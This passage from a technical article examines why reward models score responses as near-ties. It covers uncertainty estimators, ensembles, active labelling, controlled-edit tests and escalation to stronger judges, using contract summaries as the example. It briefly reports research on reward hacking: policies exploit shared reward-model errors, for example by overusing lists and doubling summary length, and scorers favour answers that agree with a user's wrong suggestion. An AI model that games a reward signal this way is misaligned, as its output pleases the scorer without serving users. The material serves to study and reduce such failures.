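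Monte Carlo dropout estimates uncertainty using a single trained network. It scores the same response many times, switching off a random part of the network each time, and uses the spread of the scores as the estimate. This takes little compute, but Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, note evidence that it approximates the true uncertainty poorly.

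A Bayesian last layer keeps the network's features fixed and treats only the final weights as uncertain. Each weight starts with a bell curve centred on zero, and each training pair narrows the curves for the features in which its two responses differ. In the example with two features, if both curves start with a variance of 1 and 100 training pairs differ by 1 in fluency but not in the notice period, the simplified version that *RewardUQ* uses reduces the variance of the fluency weight to 1/101, a standard deviation of about 0.1. The variance of the notice-period weight stays at 1. Two summaries that differ only by 1 in the notice-period feature then have an expected gap of 0, but the standard deviation of 1 correctly indicates that their tied scores are weak evidence that they are equally good.

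This works only if the fixed network has a feature that reflects the notice period. If it doesn't, the two summaries have the same features, and both the gap and its standard deviation are zero.

The remaining approach has one network predict a distribution of rewards for each response, like the distributional models in the previous section. In *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025) train a network to predict the distribution's mean and standard deviation, and define a response's uncertainty as the average overlap between its distribution and those of other responses. When they reversed a growing share of the training labels, uncertainty rose until about half were reversed, then fell as the reversed preference became the consistent one. Uncertainty was also 48 to 110 percent higher on mathematics, legal, Chinese and Japanese data than on familiar chat data.

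Conflicting labels and unfamiliar inputs therefore both raise the estimate, and a high value does not show which one caused it. The overlap measure has another drawback for near-ties, because a response with a typical score overlaps with more of the other responses than one with an extreme score does. It therefore counts as more uncertain even if its predicted spread is the same.

In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026) build a reward model that separately represents epistemic uncertainty, through random final weights shared by all responses, and aleatoric uncertainty, through random features for each response. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) argues that distributions should replace single scores, and derives an adjusted reward for training from these distributions.

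### How the estimators compare

*RewardUQ* compared four estimators: ensembles of heads, ensembles of adapters, dropout and a Bayesian last layer. The researchers trained them on three preference datasets of about 62,000 to 273,000 pairs, using networks of 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, and tested them on RewardBench, a set of pairs in which one response is known to be better. (They ran adapters and dropout only up to 4 billion parameters because of the cost.)

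The evaluation measured accuracy, calibration, and how confident each estimator was when it was right and when it was wrong. Each response got a range of plausible scores, and a prediction counted as confident if the two responses' ranges did not overlap. A combined ranking score rewarded confidence in correct predictions and penalised confidence in wrong ones.

The Bayesian last layer did best in most settings, but the ensemble of heads beat it on UltraFeedback, one of the three datasets. The network's size and earlier training mattered most. Both methods that keep the network frozen did much better when it had already been trained as a reward model than when it was a general language model. Adapters and dropout depended less on the earlier training, because their own training changes the network. This fits the notice-period example, where a last layer is only as good as the features it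 receives. Larger networks brought diminishing gains, which the researchers attributed to overconfidence.

These results can help in choosing an estimator, but they do not show how well each one detects missing coverage, because RewardBench does not mark which pairs lie outside the training data. The overlap rule is also stricter than a test based on the gap between each model's two scores. Suppose three models score response A at 1, 2 and 3, and response B at 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5. All three score A higher by 0.5, but the ranges overlap, so the prediction counts as unconfident.

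### When every model makes the same mistake

An ensemble can reveal an error only if its members don't all make it. Eisenstein and colleagues studied this with T5 language models, which are small by today's standards. They pretrained five copies at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and fine-tuned each copy five times for each task. For each task and size, the resulting 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on data like their training set. But when two models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 responses, they chose different ones more than half the time.

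Reward models that shared a pretraining run made more of the same errors, so ensembles of models from different runs worked better. In one test, reward models with 3 billion parameters selected summaries of Reddit posts, and a larger reward model compared the selected summaries with the policy's ordinary ones. The larger model rated the selected summary higher 85.3 percent of the time when a single model selected it, 87.3 percent when the selection used the average score of five models from the same pretraining run, and 90 percent when the five models came from different runs.

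Even the better ensembles had errors that all their members shared. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained an assistant against one of them, about half of its answers were lists, compared with roughly 8 percent of responses in the preference data. A summarisation policy doubled the length of its summaries. The researchers' explanation is that ensembles give good estimates near the boundary between preferred and rejected responses, but far from the training data all members may extrapolate in the same wrong direction. They expect dropout to have the same weakness.

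*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) explains mathematically why adding members to an ensemble doesn't fix this. Suppose A misstates the notice period and is really worse than B by 2 points, so the true gap, A's score minus B's, is −2. Suppose also that the training process produces models whose gaps vary around 0.02 with a standard deviation of 0.98. The average of five such models typically lies within about 0.44 of 0.02, and the average of 100 within about 0.1. Adding models brings the average closer to 0.02, not to the true gap of −2.

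Their theorem extends this to the trained policy. As the ensemble grows, the true quality of a policy trained on the ensemble's average score approaches that of a policy trained on the models' expected score, and the difference shrinks in proportion to 1/√n for n models. If the expected score is correct, the policy approaches the best achievable result. Otherwise, it inherits that score's bias. The theorem assumes that scores are bounded and that the models come independently from the same training process, and the paper does not test it on real ensembles. It suggests that varying the pretraining helps because this changes the process that produces the models, whereas another fine-tuning seed only adds another model from the same process.

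Low disagreement therefore does not rule out any of the five causes of a near-tie. Models trained on the same labels will agree on a gap near zero if the summaries are equally good, if the managers' and lawyers' preferences cancel out, if the texts are almost identical, or if no model responds to the notice period. They could also agree because of missing coverage. If unfamiliar inputs push outputs towards a constant, as Kang and colleagues found in other networks, all five models could score the responses equally. High disagreement is more informative if it is high compared with the models' usual disagreement on familiar prompts.

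### Choosing which comparisons to label

When the models disagree, new labels can settle the matter. In active learning, a developer trains a reward model, uses its uncertainty to choose which pairs to label next, adds the labels to the data, retrains, and repeats. Zhou and Biyik use a common rule, which picks the pair whose label should provide the most information about the model's parameters:

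expected information = entropy of the average prediction − average entropy of the individual models' predictions.

Entropy measures how unpredictable a label is, and reaches its maximum of 1 bit when the two choices are equally likely. In both rows of the earlier table, the average prediction is nearly even, so the first term is almost exactly 1 bit. In case 1, the individual predictions have an average entropy of 0.88 bits, which makes a label worth about 0.12 bits. In case 2, every model already predicts an almost even split, and a label is worth about 0.00004 bits. A rule that simply looked for near-ties would treat the two pairs alike. (Zhou and Biyik tested their method on simulated control tasks, not on language models.)

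*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) starts from the opposite intuition, that near-ties are the most informative pairs to label because they are the most ambiguous. The Bradley–Terry model partly supports this. The information a label provides about the final weights is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability, and also grows with the difference between the two responses' features. The first factor is 0.25 for an even split and 0.045 for a reward gap of 3, so if two pairs differ equally in their features, a label on the evenly split pair provides over five times as much information. But a label provides almost no information if the two responses are nearly the same text, because their features barely differ. It also adds little if earlier labels have already determined the relevant weights or shown that readers are evenly divided.

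Experiments on language models give only weak support for seeking uncertainty of any kind. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) generated responses to each prompt with 30 language models, used various rules to choose two of them, and had an LLM judge label the pair. They then trained a new reward model on the dataset from each rule and tested it on RewardBench 2. Training on random pairs raised the score by 0.278 over the starting model, and training on the pairs with the most uncertain preference raised it by 0.297. The difference is below the researchers' significance threshold of 0.02. Pairs with the largest plausible difference in quality did better, raising the score by 0.339. The researchers think such pairs provide a clearer training signal than pairs of similarly strong answers.

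Every prompt in that experiment received one comparison, so the rules selected only responses, not prompts. A developer with no contract data mainly needs to choose the right prompts, which the experiment did not test.

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Lee et al., 2026) tested prompt selection while training policies of up to 7 billion parameters directly on fresh comparisons. Selection had no consistent advantage over random choice, and each cycle took about 20 times as long. It did prevent occasional collapses in general ability for one small model. However, the selection rule favoured prompts on which the policy's own responses were least predictable, which is different from uncertainty in a reward model. For example, a request for a poem has many likely responses, however well the reward model can score them.

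For the contract summaries, it would be reasonable to collect labels on pairs where the reward models disagree, from annotators who check each summary against the contract. A stronger LLM judge could supply some of these labels, and *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (2025) suggests feeding such labels back into the reward model's training. If the retrained models then all score the same summary higher, missing data was the problem. If they all give the two summaries nearly equal scores, the next step is to check whether individual annotators were also indifferent or had strong preferences that cancelled out.

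## Qualities the score does not respond to

Suppose the developer collects comparisons of many contract summaries and retrains the five reward models. All five still score summary A, which gives the wrong notice period, about the same as the other summaries. Missing data can no longer explain the near-tie, but their scores may not respond to a quality that matters.

A quality is omitted if changing it, with everything else about the response held fixed, changes how good the response is but not its score. Let A* be summary A with "thirty days" corrected to "ninety days". The accuracy of the notice period is an omitted quality on this prompt if

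true quality(A*) − true quality(A) > 0, but score(A*) − score(A) ≈ 0,

where ≈ means equal to within the scorer's noise. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, average the score difference over many responses and call the result an average treatment effect, a term borrowed from the statistics of cause and effect.

Testing whether the score responds to a quality requires holding everything else fixed. *Reward Blindness* (Muraleedharan Nair, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses a looser measure, comparing the average score of responses that contain an error with the average score of those that don't. If policies that get notice periods wrong also write clumsily, these averages will differ even for a scorer that responds only to clumsiness.

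Their own example is clear, though. Language models turn questions into database queries and get a reward of 1 if the query returns the right result and 0 otherwise. For "How many female students are enrolled?", one query needlessly brings in a table of courses. It returns the right count and earns 1, the same as a query without that table, but it is slower and more likely to break when the database changes. A query whose only mistake is to look for "Female" where the database has "F" earns 0, the same as nonsense.

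### Where the quality gets lost

The reward model may never receive the information it needs to tell two responses apart. If a user attaches the contract as a file and the developer passes only the request and the summary to the reward model, a summary that says thirty days and one that says ninety look equally plausible. A length limit that cuts off the end of a long contract has the same effect.

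*Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (Ghafouri, 2026) measured how much this matters for LLM judges. The study took correct records of AI agents working in a simulated hospital record system and planted one error in each of 416 copies, such as a skipped laboratory test or a tenfold overdose. Six judges assessed the faulty and correct versions separately. Each judge's score was the share of pairs in which it flagged only the faulty version, minus the share in which it flagged only the correct one, so a judge that flagged everything would score zero.

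| What the judge saw | Score on errors that left the final answer unchanged | Score on errors that changed it | Correct records flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task and final answer | −0.01 | 0.00 | 54% |
| Also the agent's actions | 0.46 | 0.16 | 39% |
| Also the record system's replies | 0.81 | 0.68 | 7% |
| Also the agent's reasoning | 0.81 | 0.59 | 6% |

The first score in the top row had to be about zero because the judge received identical inputs. The second did not have to be, but a wrong laboratory value presumably looks as plausible as the right one to a judge that cannot see the patient's record. The judge did slightly worse on errors that changed the answer when it also received the agent's own account of its reasoning.

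Labels can also fail to reflect a quality. Perhaps the annotators had the contract in front of them but chose the summary that read best, without checking the notice period. Many pairs differ in the notice period, but the labels are unrelated to it, so its estimated weight is zero. More labels from the same annotators would only make that estimate more precise. Missing coverage, by contrast, leaves the weight undetermined.

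A reward model may also miss a quality that the labels do reflect, because it learns something easier that usually goes with it. Suppose annotators always choose the accurate summary, which is the longer one in 90 percent of the training pairs. A model that only measures length can match 90 percent of the labels, and it fits them best when it scores the longer summary 2.2 higher. In Bradley–Terry training, each pair pushes the chosen summary's score up relative to the other's, in proportion to 1 − P, where P is the probability the model gives to the annotator's choice. Before the model has learned anything, the average push towards accuracy is 0.5. Once it has learned length, the average is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. Half of that comes from the 10 percent of pairs in which the accurate summary is shorter, and a large network may memorise those pairs instead of learning to judge accuracy.

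When a reward model cannot distinguish responses by quality, its score often tracks length instead. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) trained reward models on human comparisons after swapping a growing share of the labels. The correlation between score and length rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.39 with half of them swapped, when the labels contained no information about quality.

Some reward models barely use information they are given. *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) studied models that score solutions to mathematics problems. When one of these models picked the best of 16 solutions, its average accuracy over four benchmarks was 66.5 percent with the question in its input and 66.1 percent without it. Replacing the numbers in the question with random ones changed the scores much more than removing the question did. The scores therefore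 did reflect clashes between a solution and its question, but they seem to have depended mostly on whether the solution was internally consistent. A single wrong notice period contradicts the contract but nothing else in the summary, so such a model could easily miss it.

### Why ordinary checks miss it

A reward model's failure to score a quality is hard to detect. The model gives the same response the same score every time, and comparing the members of an ensemble doesn't reveal the omission if they all learned from the same labels.

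Accuracy on held-out labels also does little to reveal a quality that the model ignores. Suppose the notice period decides which summary is better in 4 percent of the test pairs. A model that ignores it gets about half of those pairs right by chance, so it loses only 2 percentage points of accuracy. If the test set's annotators also ignored notice periods, it loses none. In *Aligning to Illusions*, swapping 10 percent of the training labels lowered accuracy by 0.9 points.

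A reward model can score well on a general benchmark and still miss the quality in question. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) reports that a Skywork model scored 94.0 on RewardBench, the second-highest result in the comparison, but only about 65 percent on two tests of moral judgment. A benchmark can also miss the same quality as the reward model. Ghafouri deleted a required laboratory check from 38 records, and the original benchmark's grader accepted all 38.

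### Testing with controlled edits

The direct way to find out whether a score responds to a quality is to change that quality and see what happens. For the notice period, the test goes like this:

1. Copy summary A and change "thirty" to "ninety", leaving every other word alone.
2. Make other copies with edits that should not matter, such as "must give" to "has to give".
3. Make one edit that any useful scorer should notice, such as swapping the landlord and the tenant throughout.
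4. Score all the copies with the same prompt, and compare the changes.

Suppose the results are as follows.

| Edit to summary A | Score | Change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.31 | |
| Correct the notice period | 2.33 | +0.02 |
| "must give" to "has to give" | 2.24 | −0.07 |
| "thirty days" to "30 days" | 2.40 | +0.09 |
| Swap landlord and tenant | 1.21 | −1.10 |

Correcting a serious error changed the score less than harmless rewording did. The last row shows that the content of contracts has some effect on the score.

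One summary is not enough, since a change of 0.02 could be a small real effect or noise. If irrelevant details move each difference by about 0.1, averaging over 100 contracts reduces the margin of error to about 0.02. The average can still mislead, because the scorer might give higher scores to the phrase "ninety days" whatever the contract's notice period. The developer should repeat the test with a version of the contract that requires thirty days' notice. The summary that says "thirty" will now score higher if the scorer uses the contract, but not if it only rewards the phrase "ninety days". The developer should compare the gap between the two summaries' scores under each contract, because changing the prompt can shift both scores.

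The test also needs a tolerance suited to the scorer's scale. *Judging the Justification* (2026), which tested scores for written justifications, counted a harmful edit as detected only if the score dropped by more than 0.05. It counted a drop that large after a harmless edit as a false positive.

### Edits that change too much, and edits nobody makes

A developer can easily change one number in a response, but testing completeness or tone usually means asking a language model to rewrite the response, and the rewrite tends to change other things too.

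Reber and colleagues demonstrated the problem by testing whether starting a film review with a vowel, which should be irrelevant, affects its score. They added typos only to the reviews that started with a vowel. GPT-4o rewrote one of these to start with a consonant but also fixed its typos, and the score rose from −7.6 to −5.6. Comparing these two scores suggests that starting with a vowel lowers the score by 2 points. Their remedy is to rewrite the rewrite, restoring the original quality, and compare the two rewritten versions. The second rewrite started with a vowel again, had no typos, and also scored −5.6, so the estimated effect was zero.

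This correction works if the unintended changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite, and if their effect on the score adds to that of the quality being tested. It could fail for completeness, because a model will almost always make a summary longer when it adds missing conditions and shorter when it removes them, so the correction would still leave a difference in length.

The planted errors also need checking. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) used an LLM judge to confirm that each error planted in a medical answer was of the intended type, could plausibly change the patient's diagnosis or treatment, and fitted grammatically into the text. Clinicians also reviewed the data. Knowing which edits should be harmless can be just as hard. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) therefore collected human preferences on 100 edited pairs for each feature, such as jargon, and measured how often the reward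 model disagreed with the majority.

Reward models may also detect planted errors more easily than natural ones. When Malik and colleagues built the factuality part of RewardBench 2, they took some wrong answers from language models told to make subtle mistakes and others from models that erred without being told to. Reward models had the most trouble when all the wrong answers contained natural errors. A reward model that passes an edit test may therefore still miss natural errors, which makes passing weaker evidence than failing.

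The most serious limitation is that a developer can only test qualities they have thought of. A developer who never considers notice periods, for example, won't edit one to see whether the score changes.

### Style against substance

The largest body of evidence on qualities that don't affect reward model scores comes from tests that set correctness against style. *RM-Bench* (2024) pairs correct and incorrect responses and presents each in three styles: short, longer, and longer with formatting. According to *Patterning in Practice* (2026), the benchmark groups the pairs by whether the correct response's style is more elaborate than the incorrect one's, the same, or plainer. Guessing would give 50 percent accuracy in each group.

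Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *DynaCF*, report these accuracies for two published Skywork models and for two Qwen3 models that they trained in the ordinary way:

| Reward model | Correct response more elaborate | Same style | Correct response plainer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 27 billion parameters | 78.0% | 69.2% | 54.9% |
| Skywork, 8 billion | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 90.3% | 76.6% | 49.8% |
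| Qwen3, 4 billion | 91.3% | 74.4% | 41.3% |

The middle column best shows whether a model ignores correctness. A scorer that did would get 50 percent there, so these models do respond to it. The differences between the columns show how often style outweighs correctness. Results also vary by subject. Averaged over all style combinations, the two Skywork models reached 92 and 96 percent on safety but only 53 and 55 percent on code, close to what a scorer that ignored programming errors would get.

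In some cases the reward model seems to have the relevant information but give it too little weight. Liu, Miao and colleagues (*BiasReducer*, 2026) adjusted only the final layer of five reward models to make the scores depend less on attributes such as length and confidence. Average accuracy on the hardest part of RM-Bench, where the correct response is plainer, rose from 52.5 to 60.8 percent. The rest of each network stayed the same, so its features must already have contained some information about correctness that the original scores did not fully reflect.

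Newer models have different weaknesses. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models, including the one that led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard at the time. Putting "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before the correct answer reduced accuracy by 22.6 percent on average. Several recent models, whose developers had tried to remove the preference for length, were instead more likely to choose a wrong answer if the correct one was wordy. When the researchers added a wrong suggestion from the user to questions that each model had answered correctly, the models chose the answer that agreed with the user in 24 to 63 percent of cases.

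A score that does not respond to style may not respond to substance either. *Reward Under Attack* (2026) found that two models for scoring mathematical reasoning were almost unaffected by rephrasing and extra words, yet often gave high scores to solutions with corrupted reasoning.

### Training reward models to notice

Edited responses can also serve as training data. In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) ask a language model which qualities should determine how good an answer is, such as accuracy or relevance. The model then rewrites answers to make them better or worse in one of these respects. For example, the training data might pair a summary that gives the right notice period with a copy that gives the wrong one, and label the first as better.

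The researchers also take existing pairs of answers, attach them to an unrelated question, and label them as ties. Neither answer is useful for the new question, so the reward model learns to score them equally, however long or polished they are. Before training, the researchers discard the new pairs that an ordinary reward model already gets right with confidence.

With a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model and Bradley–Terry training, accuracy on RewardBench was 79.1 percent for ordinary training, 83.5 percent for an earlier data-augmentation method called RRM, and 85.5 percent for the new method. Most of the improvement over RRM was on safety, from 73.1 to 84.1 percent. On the harder chat questions, accuracy fell from 69.2 to 65.8 percent. The method needs no list of irrelevant attributes such as length, but the language model must list the relevant ones. If it lists clarity and completeness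 but omits deadlines, the reward model gets no new pairs that contrast notice periods.

DynaCF changes how much each preference pair counts in training without changing its label. Before training, simple rules produce versions of the preferred response with plainer formatting, tone or wording. During training, the method measures how much these edits change the gap between the preferred and rejected responses, and gives less weight to pairs where the change is large. For example, if the preferred summary scores 2.0 above the rejected one, but only 1.4 above it with its headings removed, the change is 0.6 and the pair gets a weight of 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. The pair gets a further penalty if an edit reverses the ranking, but no weight goes below 0.1.

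When the correct response was plainer, DynaCF raised accuracy from 41.3 to 50.0 percent for the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and from 49.8 to 54.4 percent for the 8-billion-parameter model. Fixed weights computed before training reduced the smaller model's accuracy to 38.5 percent, probably because the model had not yet learned the shortcuts that the weights were meant to discourage. DynaCF suits cases where the labels reflect a quality but the model has learned an easier substitute. If the annotators ignored notice periods, reweighting their labels cannot restore the missing information.

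*Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025) describes a method that needs no list of qualities, because it uses the reward model to search for that model's own errors. To find good responses with bad scores, the method uses a policy trained on the human preferences to write a response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the search favours whichever of the policy's most likely next tokens lower the reward. To find bad responses with good scores, it uses a policy trained on reversed preferences and favours tokens that raise the reward.

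The search found that a rambling refusal to suggest a shampoo-bottle prank scored −3.56, while a response that proposed cat litter and crushed vitamins, which might cause an allergic reaction, scored 0.73. Not every reader would agree that the refusal was better. The researchers generated such variants for 5 percent of the training pairs, added the failures to the training data with corrected labels, and retrained the model. The new model was, on average, less easily misled by padding, repetition and misspelling, but slightly more easily by capital letters. Its accuracy on ordinary test pairs fell from 63.3 to 62.7 percent on one dataset and from 68.8 to 67.0 percent on the other.

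The search produces examples of failures without explaining them, so a person still has to work out what they have in common. It also depends on the original labels to distinguish good responses from bad. A policy trained on reversed preferences will write summaries with the faults that annotators penalised. If they never penalised wrong notice periods, the training does not particularly encourage that error, and the search is unlikely to find it.

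## Tests that separate the causes

A developer who finds four contract summaries scored at 2.31, 2.29, 2.30 and 2.28 can run six tests. The first needs only more calls to the reward model, and the last needs lawyers' time.

1. Reword the summaries and score them again.
2. Compare the texts with one another.
3. Compare the gaps that several reward models give.
4. Make a small improvement to one summary, and plant a flaw in another copy.
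5. Ask a stronger or better-informed judge.
6. Collect careful labels from several people.

The order is only a default. A developer who already has several reward models can compare them cheaply, but training five costs far more than a few hundred calls to a commercial judge.

### Rescoring to measure noise

A trained reward model gives the same text almost exactly the same score every time, so the developer learns more by rewording the summaries than by scoring them again. Suppose the developer makes ten harmless rewordings of each summary, and the scores within each set have a standard deviation of 0.1. Each summary's average then has a standard error of about 0.03. If all four averages fall between 2.27 and 2.33, the summaries are still nearly tied. If D's rewordings average 2.6, its original wording happened to score badly and there was no near-tie. Confirming a gap as small as 0.03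 would take about 85 rewordings of each summary.

Wu and colleagues used fixed templates for some of their rewordings, such as adding spaces around punctuation, and automatic methods for others. The automatic rewordings look more natural but can change the meaning, so for several of these methods the researchers generated a new version whenever the text differed too much from the original. Such a filter could easily pass a paraphrase that changed "thirty days" to "one month", which may be a different period in a contract.

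Repeating the call does help with LLM judges. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had two small OpenAI models compare 29 pairs of good answers 50 times each. On average, 13.6 percent of verdicts differed from the judge's majority verdict. The median was 4 to 6 percent, but the rate exceeded 20 percent on more than a quarter of the questions. It took 11 votes on average to match the 50-vote verdict with 95 percent probability.

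Repeating a request can also understate the noise. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested JEV, a commercial service that returns a verdict with a probability for each option and writes no text. JEV never changed its decision in 96 repeated requests, but it changed 4 of 48 decisions when the researchers paraphrased the instructions. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of essay scoring, found that 38 to 100 percent of the variance between repeated scores came from the sampling temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words. Setting the temperature to zero makes a judge more consistent but not more accurate.

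Noise is best reported in the units of the score. Reliability coefficients, which give the share of variance that comes from real differences between responses, depend on which responses were scored. With noise of 0.1, the coefficient is 0.99 if the responses' true scores have a standard deviation of 1, but 0.20 if the standard deviation is 0.05. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) gives an example in which a judge's coefficient was 0.52, and a scorer that made no errors would have had the same coefficient on those responses. So when responses are nearly tied, a low coefficient is not evidence of a bad scorer. It is more useful to compare the noise with the spread within the group of responses. *ArenaRL* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that the two were about equal in one group of agent responses.

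### Whether the candidates differ

A common way to compare texts is to convert each into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, sampled 50 responses from each of 25 models to 100 open-ended requests. In 79 percent of cases, the average embedding similarity among one model's responses to a request exceeded 0.8, where 1 means identical.

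That figure is hard to interpret without a baseline from the same prompt. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) found that 20 to 32 percent of pairs that answered the same prompt with different ideas also exceeded 0.8. Part of the similarity comes from answering the same question, so four summaries of one clause will look alike by this measure even if one of them has the wrong notice period.

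For factual tasks it is better to extract the answers. The developer has a language model list the parties, deadlines and penalties in each summary, then compares the lists. If A gives thirty days and the others ninety, the candidates differ in something that matters, and one look at the contract settles which is right. Extraction makes mistakes too. When Li and colleagues had JEV extract the chosen option from 150 multiple-choice replies for a program to check, the resulting grades matched the labels 86.0 percent of the time, compared with 91.3 percent when JEV graded the replies directly. (A difference of that size could be chance.)

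If the lists match, the four summaries may all be right or may all share an error. Adding other responses can help, but taking them from different models may not add much variety. Jiang and colleagues measured average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82 between different models' responses, and two Qwen models wrote the same social-media motto word for word. Schaeffer and colleagues found that changing the prompt reliably made responses more varied, so asking the policy for a different kind of summary is worth trying first.

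It also helps to add one summary from a much stronger model and one deliberately poor one. If these score 3.1 and 0.9, the reward model can tell some contract summaries apart, and the original four may have been too similar. If all six score about 2.3, the reward model needs checking.

### Disagreement, improvements and planted flaws

Unusually wide disagreement among reward models about the gap from A to B suggests missing training data, but narrow disagreement rules out very little. A developer with access to the training data should also search it for contracts, which takes minutes. *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions* (2026) saves human effort by sending people the pairs on which two reward models' preferences differ most.

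The developer can then make small improvements to the summaries and plant flaws in them to see which changes affect the score. The same edited summaries should go to every judge and annotator the developer plans to rely on later. If a judge misses a planted error in the notice period, its verdict that A and B are tied is weak evidence that they are equally good.

For contracts, *Better Call CLAUSE* (2025) provides a set of flaws planted in real documents. Some contradict another part of the contract, and others conflict with outside law. A legal expert confirmed that the categories were realistic, and three language-processing researchers checked 13,275 of the flaws, a quarter of the dataset. The conflicts with outside law matter here because a reader who compares a summary only with the contract cannot detect them.

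### Sending uncertain comparisons to a stronger judge

A strong judge is too slow and expensive to use on every comparison during training, so several recent systems call one only when a cheaper scorer is unsure. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* does this with a pairwise reward model, which reads two responses together and predicts the gap between them. The researchers trained it on 6,766 human comparisons. One further pass through the data then measured which kinds of pairs the training set covered well. For a new pair, the model computes

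u = √(1 + λ × variance),

where the variance is small if the pair's features resemble those of the training pairs and large if they do not, and λ is a fixed scaling factor. If u exceeds a threshold, the pair goes to DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. The judge can choose either response or call a tie, which sets the gap to zero.

This decision does not depend on the size of the predicted gap. A familiar pair stays with the reward model even if its gap is 0.02, and an unfamiliar pair goes to the judge even if its gap is 3. The researchers reason that a small gap on familiar material reflects divided preferences, which a stronger judge cannot resolve.

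They compared this rule with sending the same number of pairs at random, on two benchmarks:

| Benchmark and share sent to the judge | Accuracy, uncertain pairs sent | Accuracy, random pairs sent | Running time, uncertain pairs sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, none | 87.3% | 87.3% | 107 s |
| RewardBench, 9.2% | 89.2% | 87.5% | 245 s |
| RewardBench, 42.5% | 91.6% | 89.1% | 609 s |
| RewardBench, all | 92.3% | 92.3% | 1,113 s |
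| RM-Bench, none | 68.0% | 68.0% | 518 s |
| RM-Bench, 10.7% | 71.6% | 70.0% | 1,113 s |
| RM-Bench, 44.1% | 81.9% | 77.1% | 3,007 s |
| RM-Bench, all | 88.1% | 88.1% | 5,642 s |

On RewardBench, sending 42.5 percent of pairs to the judge captured most of the possible gain in a little over half the time. The effect on trained policies was smaller. With 18.3 percent of pairs sent to the judge, the policy won 29.8 percent of comparisons on Arena-Hard, a chat benchmark, against 28.1 percent without the judge and 28.5 percent with random selection. Both differences are within the benchmark's margin of error of about 2 points.

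This rule helps mainly when the cause is missing coverage. If the reward model omits a quality on familiar prompts, u is low and the rule doesn't send the pair to the judge. The RM-Bench results are consistent with this. On pairs where the correct response had the plainer style, sending 44.1 percent of the benchmark to the judge raised accuracy from 44.9 to 65.3 percent, but the judge alone reached 78.9 percent. The 13.6-point gap comes from pairs that the rule left to the reward model because u was low.

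An alternative is to send only the near-ties to another judge. Li and colleagues tried this with a Skywork reward model, accepting its choice when the two scores differed by at least 4 and otherwise using GPT-6. On RewardBench, the combination was 2.8 points more accurate than GPT-6 alone. On JudgeBench, a harder test of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code, it was 6.7 points less accurate, even though it accepted only a third of Skywork's choices. About one in five of those accepted choices must therefore have been mistakes that GPT-6 would not have made. A reward model can be badly wrong on pairs it scores far apart, and checking only near-ties will miss those errors.

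JEV's stated probabilities worked better as a signal. The researchers sent a pair to GPT-6 whenever JEV's confidence fell below 0.9, a threshold they had fixed in advance. On 1,610 new pairs, 31.5 percent went to GPT-6, and the combination scored 93.4 percent, compared with 92.5 percent for GPT-6 alone, at 41 percent of the cost. On two harder sets of prompts, the researchers had to send 74 percent of pairs to GPT-6 to match its score, and saved only a quarter of the cost. The right threshold varies so much that they recommend setting it with about 100 labelled pairs from the developer's own prompts.

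None of these benchmarks includes ties, since one response in each pair is supposed to be better. The results show that uncertainty helps find wrong rankings, but not how often a judge would call one of two equally good summaries better. To guard against that, the developer should offer the judge a tie option, run each comparison in both orders, and count a win only if the judge prefers the same summary both times.

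The judge also needs the source document, in this case the contract, to check a response's claims. On summaries accompanied by their source document, JEV and two GPT models agreed with about 70 percent of the benchmark's labels on whether the text contained unsupported claims. On general answers without a source document, they agreed with only 54 to 56 percent of the labels, yet their average confidence was over 90 percent. The two sets also differ in content and in where their labels came from, so the missing document may not explain the whole difference.

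A stronger judge may also make the same mistakes as the weaker one. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that combining judges in this way often cuts costs by more than half but barely improves on the best single judge, because the judges tend to be wrong on the same items. *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026) lets every judge in the chain abstain and guarantees a chosen level of agreement with human labels on the cases the judges decide. With a target of 70 percent agreement on summaries of Reddit posts, the judges decided 93 percent of cases, and they decided fewer as the target rose. The guarantee is for agreement with the human labels, even where the labelers overlooked something.

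### Careful human labels

Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, gives a rule for the number of labels needed to detect a preference:

n ≈ 2.63 / δ²,

where δ is the distance between the true share of people who prefer one response and one half. This gives a 90 percent chance of detecting the preference at the usual 5 percent significance level. If 75 percent of people prefer B, 42 labels are enough. If 60 percent do, it takes 263. For the 50.75 percent that the reward model predicts for A over D, it would take about 47,000. (The earlier figure of 17,000 only made the margin of error as small as the preference, which would still miss it about half the time.)

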